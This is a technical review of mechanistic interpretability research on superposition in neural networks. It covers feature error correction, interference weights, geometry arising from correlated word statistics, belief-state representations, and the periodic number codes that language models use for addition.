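In a deep network, interference from one layer can add to interference from the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers. A correcting layer has to preserve changes along feature directions and suppress changes along other directions. Linsefors doubts that such correction is worthwhile in a transformer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether language models do it in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026).

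They rotated the residual stream at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect. They recorded how large a change was needed to push the response past a threshold, first for single directions and then for mixtures of two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two components of a mixture at the threshold, each divided by the amount needed when its direction is used alone. The measurements fit the curve

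$$a^p + b^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, only the overall size of the change matters. If $p > 2$, a change that mixes the two directions has to be larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect, as error correction predicts for features.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
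| Optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Difference between random prompts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The result for matched prompts also held in five other open models, but the effect is small. The median for the directions from matched prompts was 2.30, at which an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure change. In a toy model that corrects errors, the true feature directions gave values of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The language models' lower values might come from imprecise estimates of their features.

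A high $p$ would not show that a model computes more features than it has neurons. A network with a separate threshold for each feature, and plenty of room for all of them, could produce the same curve. The researchers suggest that the curve could also arise if ordinary activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and later layers return small displacements to it. In their preliminary searches, some directions with a high $p$ did not otherwise behave like features. So the language models share a pattern with the toy model, but its cause is uncertain.

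### Interference weights in a toy model

Overlapping features also make a model's weights harder to interpret, because unrelated features can have large virtual weights (direct connections through the residual stream) between them. Researchers at Anthropic use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, reports interference weights in the 2022 toy model. Compressing the features with $W$ and reading them out with $W^T$ is equivalent to using one large matrix, $U = W^T W$, that connects every input feature to every output. The task needs only a connection from each feature to itself, so the other nonzero entries, such as the overlaps between features arranged in a pentagon, are by-products of compression.

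Defining an interference weight is harder when the intended connections vary in size. Olah and colleagues compare two main definitions:

- Difference from the ideal: interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight that a network without compression would have.
- Effect on the loss: a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

These definitions can conflict. If compression has shrunk a useful weight to half its ideal size, the missing half is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is useful under the second. The first also suggests that a compressed weight is an ideal weight plus noise, which isn't always true. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one axis and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, and no part of it is noise.

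In a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive. Retraining from a different random start reproduced them but gave unrelated interference weights. This model was too easy a case, because useful and interference weights had overlapped in size in an earlier one-layer language model. To reproduce that overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where $A$ is a sparse random matrix. In this network, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was useful.

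A weight's effect on the loss was a better guide. Turner and colleagues summarise the toy result as showing that this effect predicts whether a weight belongs to the circuit the network was trained to implement. Olah and colleagues judged other measures against it, such as a weight's average effect on its target. They wanted measures that need less computation because a model with ten million features has about $10^{14}$ pairs of features to test.

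### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a one-layer transformer

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They approximated its MLP with a transcoder, a second network that uses sparsely active features to imitate the MLP's output. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores to get about 331 million virtual weights. Because the model has no normalisation, these weights reproduce it exactly apart from the transcoder's error, which the researchers added back separately.

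Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" has to follow "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The full table of direct connections between tokens has 16.8 million entries, but the model builds it from two matrices with 2.1 million numbers in total, so training cannot set each entry independently. The model can still complete the word because its other paths counteract the weight toward "utions". The direct, attention and MLP paths each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

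Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token $j$ with probability $p_j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is always very unlikely when its source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is

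$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise.

For the weight from "IN" to "utions", the second term is always zero. The first is negative for any positive $w$, so the weight can only raise the loss, but it raises it very little when $p_j$ is tiny. If $p_j$ were one in a million and $w$ were 3, removing the weight would lower the loss by about a millionth of a nat (the unit of loss) each time "IN" appeared, so training puts almost no pressure on this weight. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

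Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so a weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it helped. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful and easy to interpret. But a feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, which did not help predict French.

Effectiveness was a much better guide to which virtual weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cutoff on effectiveness separates them cleanly.

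The last main finding is that removing interference still leaves far too many weights to read one by one. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, although many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or eight million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Turner and colleagues think a better choice of features might give a sparser description.

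This study identified an interference weight in a transformer trained on text and measured its effect on the model's loss. This is good evidence that the toy model's pattern also occurs in the transformer, but weaker evidence that it has the same cause, because the loss was still falling when training stopped and more training might have removed some harmful weights. Retraining the model at several widths until it converges would help to distinguish compression from incomplete training. If compression is the cause, harmful weights should do less damage in wider models.

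### What remains untested in deep models

The evidence from deep models is older and less direct. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large Anthropic model, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. Anthropic researchers sampled 1,000 features in an 18-layer research model, checked about 150 million tokens, and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive virtual weights were unused.

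An unused weight is not necessarily an interference weight. The two features might occur together in rarer text, or a strong negative weight might be what keeps the second feature off. Filtering weights by how often their features occur together can therefore discard useful inhibition. These observations show that large virtual weights can be misleading in a deep model, but they don't include each weight's effect on the loss, the measurement used to identify interference in the toy model and the one-layer transformer.

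Depth could change the result in either direction. In a deeper model, more layers write to the same stream, which should create more accidental connections, but later layers could also suppress small errors, as the perturbation experiments suggest. Unusual inputs could also change the result, because a weight that does nothing on ordinary text might matter on an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of such failures. They think safety researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but are not fully convinced.

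Measuring how every virtual weight in a large model affects the loss is impractical, but the helpfulness formula above can test weights that feed directly into the output scores with little compute. Researchers could start with the last-layer features of a deep model, adapting the formula to the model's final normalisation step, and check whether the largest weights from those features include harmful ones like the weight from "IN" to "utions".

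## What changes when features are correlated, as they are in text?

Text that mentions December often mentions Christmas too, while text in French is rarely also in Korean. In most of the toy models so far, however, each feature is active independently of the others. If every pair of features is equally likely to occur together, training doesn't favor placing any particular two next to each other.

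### Why correlation changes the best packing

Suppose again that two features, each either 0 or 1, point in opposite directions along one axis. When both are active, the network outputs 0 for both, so the squared error is 2. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected squared error is $2q$. Features that never occur together have $q = 0$, so they can share an axis without error.

If the two features usually occur together, with $q = 0.04$, the error of the opposite pair rises to 0.08, which is worse than storing one feature and dropping the other. A better solution is to give both features the same direction, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so that each reading is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. When both features are active, both readings are correctly 1. When only one is active, both readings are 0.5 and the squared error is 0.5. Exactly one feature is active with probability $2(p - q)$, so the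 expected error is $p - q$, or 0.01.

| Probability that both are active | Opposite directions | Same direction | Drop one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.0025 (independent) | 0.005 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 (usually together) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Giving two features the same direction works better than giving them opposite directions when each feature is present in more than a third of the cases where the other is ($q > p/3$). However, when only one of the features is present, the network cannot distinguish between them.

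*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this kind of help constructive interference. It also works for large groups of features. Suppose the values of all features, measured from their averages, are always combinations of $m$ patterns. A linear network with $m$ hidden dimensions can then restore every input exactly, and $P = W^{T}W$ is the projection onto those patterns. Feature $i$ contributes $P_{ii}f_i$ to its own reading, and interference from the other features contributes the remaining $(1 - P_{ii})f_i$. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to $m$. If 12 equally important features share two dimensions, each $P_{ii}$ is 2/12, so interference supplies five sixths of each correct reading.

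Elhage and colleagues had already tested correlated pairs of features in 2022. But every principal component of their data explained a lot of the variance, so projecting onto a few of them made the two features of a pair indistinguishable, as in the example above. Constructive interference is more useful when a few patterns account for most of the variation across many features, as they tend to in text.

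### Word statistics in the 2022 network

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* kept the ReLU autoencoder of 2022 and changed its data. The switch from a circle to opposite pairs, mentioned earlier, occurred in a preliminary experiment with 12 artificial months, in which neighbouring months tended to be active together. The months formed a circle when the autoencoder had fewer than six hidden dimensions and opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With 12, each month had its own dimension. A linear network would also learn the circle.

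The main experiments used Wikipedia text. Each input was a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, regardless of order. The words were the 10,000 most frequent, excluding very common function words. The training set had about 1.6 million such lists. The correlations in this data are realistic, and the features are still known.

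A narrow hidden layer and weight decay both favored constructive interference. The argument for weight decay is that it penalises the total squared length of the feature directions. A network that reads each feature separately and uses the ReLU to remove interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its total is roughly the number of features. A projection onto $m$ dimensions has a total of only $m$. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the first total is about 10,000 and the second is 200.

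In trained networks with 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay on a circle in calendar order. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.98, so the ReLU was hardly necessary for these words.

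Constructive interference and filtering by the ReLU often worked together. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raised it, and context improved the reading in 81% of the held-out samples containing "Christmas". A negative offset and the ReLU kept the reading low when those words appeared without "Christmas". The balance between the two mechanisms varied by word. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity.

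Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. For interpretability, this means that finding a word in a sensible cluster doesn't show that the network stored enough information to recover it. A network can place a word near related words because of the words it occurs with.

The comparison with language models is qualitative. The clusters and circles resemble structures that other researchers had found in such models, but the study did not measure a pretrained language model. It did include a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text, which also formed semantic clusters and a circle of months. This transformer had attention and normalisation, but it was trained to list the words that had occurred so far, which is still a form of reconstruction. Its results therefore don't show what happens when a network is trained to predict the next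 token.

### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circles in the activations of models trained on next-token prediction. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, then examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lay on a circle in the correct order, as did those for the months.

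They asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" to find out whether the models use these circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, close to the 7 and 12 expected from random guessing.

The causal test had three steps:

1. Find a plane, within the five leading principal components of the activations, in which the days or months lie on a circle.
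2. Move the activation for the day in the question to another day's point on the circle.
3. Replace everything outside that plane with its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of the original day can influence the answer.

In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this intervention shifted the answer towards the new day or month almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. It lost its effect after the models copied the information to the final token. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

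Because a plane fitted to the questions might work only for those questions, Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday test in layer 8 of Mistral with the plane they had found through the autoencoder. The average difference in score between the original answer and the new one was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (a more negative value means a stronger shift). The circle is therefore unlikely to be just a product of the fitting procedure.

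GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic, so a model doesn't have to be good at the arithmetic to develop them. This fits the idea that the circles come from word statistics and that larger models later learn to use them for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 autoencoder directions and found few interpretable shapes of this kind, but they do not know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

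### Does the order lie outside superposition?

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argued that the weekday circles reveal a gap in the theory. Suppose researchers knew all of a model's features and when each was active. If superposition were the whole explanation, any nearly perpendicular arrangement of those features would work. But if the same features were placed at random, the weekdays would lose their order, and later layers could not use the activation space in the same way. For Mendel, the important fact is this order, rather than the similarity of the weekday vectors or the small subspace they share.

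Mendel expected such structure to be common, since two-dimensional circles are the easiest kind to see. The missing theory could be a collection of separate explanations, an addition to superposition, or a replacement for it. Mendel also recommended using a broad range of toy models to develop that theory, because researchers know the correct answer in them.

Two years on, part of the gap has an explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. For words $i$ and $j$ with frequencies $P_i$ and $P_j$ and co-occurrence probability $P_{ij}$, they define

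$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, represent the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

For the months, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on the number of months between $i$ and $j$. January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December. If $C(d)$ is the value for months that are $d$ apart, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year, and month $j$ has the coordinates

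$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{12}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12},$$

up to a common scale. For $k = 1$, this is a circle in calendar order. Suppose, for example, that $C$ is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Then $\lambda_1 = 1.87$, $\lambda_2 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_3 = 1$, so the circle is the largest component. The next component goes round twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

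Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. To test the cause in word embeddings, they deleted every sentence that contained two months, and the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, which still provide information about which months are close together. A toy model whose only features are the 12 months would lose the circle, because without co-occurrences nothing would distinguish one pair of months from another.

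*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and adds a null baseline. In word embeddings based on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, the months' positions matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky, so the theory predicts spherical harmonics (the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere) in groups of three, five and seven dimensions. Storan and colleagues found these groups, in the predicted order, in the activations of five of the seven language models they tested. This is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance, because the theory specifies both the shape and the number of dimensions.

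These results weaken Mendel's claim without refuting it. Mendel's version of the superposition hypothesis already allowed for structure that follows from correlations, but Mendel doubted that a giant table of correlations would count as understanding. Symmetry makes the table much smaller. The 12 months form 66 pairs, and six numbers, one for each possible distance, describe nearly all of them. A theory of independent features thus cannot account for the order of the months, but adding correlations lets it do so. Most features have no known symmetry, however, so a correlation table may still be the best available description of them.

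### Do different models share the same overlaps?

If packing were arbitrary, two separately trained models should rarely share overlaps between unrelated features. In the toy model of interference weights, which had independent features, retraining from a different random start did produce interference unrelated to that of the first run. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for shared overlaps in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They selected pairs of autoencoder features with a cosine similarity above 0.4 but unrelated AI-written descriptions, and kept the pairs that had a similar counterpart in the other model.

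Two AI models annotated 459,229 such pairs, and at least one of them found a plausible indirect connection in 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test on 3,800 pairs, an AI judge chose which was more related: a strongly overlapping pair or a weakly overlapping one whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shared patterns carried over to larger Llama and Gemma models, though the effect was unclear for several types of feature.

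Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is not random. The 64.3% supports a modest version of this claim, that some apparently meaningless overlaps reflect weak associations the descriptions miss, possibly including one between Beethoven and frustration. The number of shared pairs is less informative than it looks, because a single autoencoder with 32,768 features has more than 500 million pairs. The overlaps could also be shared without being useful to either model, since both models learned from large amounts of English text and similar correlations in that text could produce similar overlaps.

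### Belief states in small transformers

Bags of words ignore order, but a language model has to use the order of earlier tokens to predict the next one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities together are the observer's belief state.

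One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states: $S_0$ (about to emit 0), $S_1$ (about to emit 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit a random digit). With no information, the belief is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Suppose the first token is 1. $S_0$ could not have produced it, $S_1$ would always have produced it, and $S_R$ would have done so half the time. Allowing for the move to the next state, the new belief is $(1/3, 0, 2/3)$. If the next token is 0, the belief becomes $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. In general, a token $x$ changes a belief $\eta$ to

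$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$ when the system is in state $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the starting belief is at the centre. Different points can give the same prediction for the next token. After either "10" or "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "01" the observer knows the system is in $S_R$, so the digit after next must be 0, while after "10" that digit is 1 with probability 3/4. A network that kept only its next-token prediction could not distinguish these two cases.

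Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the residual stream. For a process called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, the regression recovered the fractal from a 64-dimensional stream. The shape emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have created the fractal.

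In Mess3, next-token predictions have nearly the same geometry as belief states, so a stricter test used a second process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between belief states in the transformer matched the theoretical distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This match required activations from all the layers together. The final layer did not contain the full geometry, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next-token prediction.

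### Belief states in models trained on text

Shai and colleagues trained their transformers only on the artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead used six pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They prompted each model with 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models learned to predict the letters from the prompt alone. Over the last 5,000 positions, linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs scored extremely low.

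Other controls show that the high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. When each letter in the prompt depended at most on the letter before it, the regression still scored surprisingly well for three of the four families of process. The real sequences' advantage over this control was larger where the theory predicts a larger gap, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.86. In two families, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities did. In a third, the result varied, and in Mess3 this comparison cannot distinguish the two.

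Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in the residual stream at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting an unrelated random belief had no such effect. But a belief contains the next-token prediction, so the intervention may have worked only by changing that prediction. The study shows that the toy pattern can appear in pretrained language models, but only while they read artificial sequences.

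*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text while keeping the hidden states known. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated autoencoder directions at a time. The directions were assigned positions on a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

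Linear regression recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. On the same documents, it reached 0.41 for a control transformer trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. Most of the score therefore came from distinguishing the eight styles of text, and only 0.08 came from learning the ring. As the theory predicts, the gap disappeared before the first switch in each document, where information about the ring is useless.

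Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight states and found that the averages formed a ring. The ring was partly an artefact. For a few tokens after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two leading principal components, but a weaker version remained in other directions. A circle in the true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The mean over all orders is exactly 2/7, or about 29%, so the effect is small even though the true order ranked first. In the control transformers, the true order ranked near the middle. Because changing the transitions removed the ring, the result is evidence of a shared cause in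 an intermediate model.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody has a list of its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of autoencoder features whose combined activations fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. Three of the random feature groups used as a null baseline also passed the geometric screening.

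The main test compared predicting the model's next-token probabilities from a point's full position in the shape with predicting them from the best single feature in the group. The full position did better for five of the 13 candidates, on points near the corners, in the interior, or both, and for none of the three random groups. Levinson treats this contrast as the central result, but three random groups are a very small baseline. If five of the 16 groups passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were candidates or random, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. A position in a triangle also contains two independent numbers, so it can predict better than one feature even if it isn't a belief.

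The steering results were inconclusive. The best candidate, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.419, but one random group scored 0.358, higher than most of the candidates that qualified for this test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and belief-state geometry in a language model reading ordinary text remains unproven.

### Did the toy approach fail, or only its inputs?

The toy approach works for clusters and circles if the inputs are correlated rather than independent. The best evidence is the bag-of-words experiment, which kept the 2022 network and loss but used realistic word statistics as input. That change was enough to produce shapes much closer to those in language models.

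Geometry can also come from what a network has to compute, not only from its inputs. In another experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a small network learned to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode the map reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

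Word statistics and computation could each contribute to the circle of months in a large language model. A direct test would be to retrain a small language model on text in which the month names are randomly permuted, with a different permutation for each document. All pairs of months would then co-occur equally often across the collection, and no month name would be associated with a particular season. If word statistics produce the circle, it should disappear. Adding correct date calculations that cover all intervals equally would then test whether computation alone brings it back.

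## Do the circles of modular arithmetic reappear when language models add?

Word statistics can explain the circle of months, but not the circles in networks that learn modular addition, where every pair of numbers can occur equally often. Addition modulo $p$ is ordinary addition that wraps round at $p$, like the hours on a clock. The circles arise because they help the network compute the answer, so both the shape and the algorithm that uses it could carry over to a language model.

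### Adding numbers by adding angles

A network can represent the number $n$ as the angle $2\pi kn/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of $p$ do. The activations hold the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so the network needs the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

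With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each step is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, the network starts from 240 and 210 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.866 for 8, and −0.866 and −0.5 for 7, so the sum has

$$\cos = (-0.5)(-0.866) - (-0.866)(-0.5) = 0, \qquad \sin = (-0.866)^2 + (-0.5)^2 = 1.$$

This is the point at 90 degrees, which represents 3, and $8 + 7 = 15$ is indeed 3 modulo 12.

To read out the answer, the network can score each candidate $c$ by the dot product of its point with the point for the sum, which equals $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. Here the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. Adding the scores from a second circle with $k = 5$ widens the gap, because the correct answer then scores 2 while the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, score only 1.

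The products in the identities are the difficult part to compute, because a weighted sum cannot multiply two activations. This takes a nonlinear layer, for example one whose neurons square their input, which can compute a product exactly since $xy = \tfrac14[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$.

Andrey Gromov's *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023) reported periodic solutions in an MLP. The same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and proposed that it adds by rotation, a method now called the Clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead to a different method, which they named Pizza.

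The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of the points for 8 and 7 lies at 225 degrees, halfway between them, and the MLP then doubles this angle to 450 degrees, which is again 90. This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 2 and 8, because their points average to zero, which has no angle. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not at another, so the network can compensate by using several frequencies. Both algorithms use the same circles, so even in a one-layer transformer, finding a circle doesn't identify the algorithm.

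### Periodic codes for numbers in language models

Decimal numbers have cycles even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and evenness every two. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found these cycles in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, each a single token, and it answered 99.7% of held-out problems correctly. They then converted each block's output into scores for the possible answers and split the scores into waves. Among the waves with short periods, the strongest repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

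Long and short waves do different jobs. For $15 + 93$, long waves favor all numbers near 108, while a wave with period 10 favors every number that ends in 8. Together they single out 108. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out one kind of wave at a time:

| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% correct | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% correct | 78.4% | 27.1% |

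Without long waves in the MLP outputs, the model typically got the last digit right but was wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention outputs, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 with only four worked examples in the prompt, so the waves don't require fine-tuning.

Amit Levy and Mor Geva instead described the representation as a code for decimal digits, with the values of a digit arranged on a circle. For the last digit, this is the same as a feature with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined periodic and linear parts into a "generalized helix". They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear combination of

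$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

nine functions in all. The linear part advances while the four circles turn.

They tested this shape causally in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They took a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much the score of the answer $a + b$ rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix and by 8.34 with the real activation for $a$. It rose by 6.13 with nine principal components and by 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. Without its linear part, the helix still raised the score by 6.83, so the circles accounted for most of its effect. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

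This is strong evidence that the models use a periodic code when they add. But the helix doesn't fully describe how they represent numbers. It did worse than principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, MLP blocks 14–18 build a helix for $a + b$, and later blocks turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and they say that Nanda and colleagues could not do so in the small transformer either. The Pizza algorithm would also start with circles for the two numbers and end with one for the sum, so the experiments don't settle how the models get from one to the other.

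### An algorithm or many rules of thumb?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied individual neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B, where about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to answer simple problems correctly. Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For $226 - 68$, its small contribution adds to those of other neurons, such as ones that respond to an even first number, to make 158 the top answer.

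Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is unsurprising because several rules apply to each problem.

Much of the disagreement with the periodic accounts is about how to describe the same neurons. A rule for even numbers is a feature with period 2, a rule for the last digit has period 10, and a rule for a range resembles a long wave. Zhou and colleagues' combination of rough size and exact remainder could look like a collection of rules when examined neuron by neuron. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

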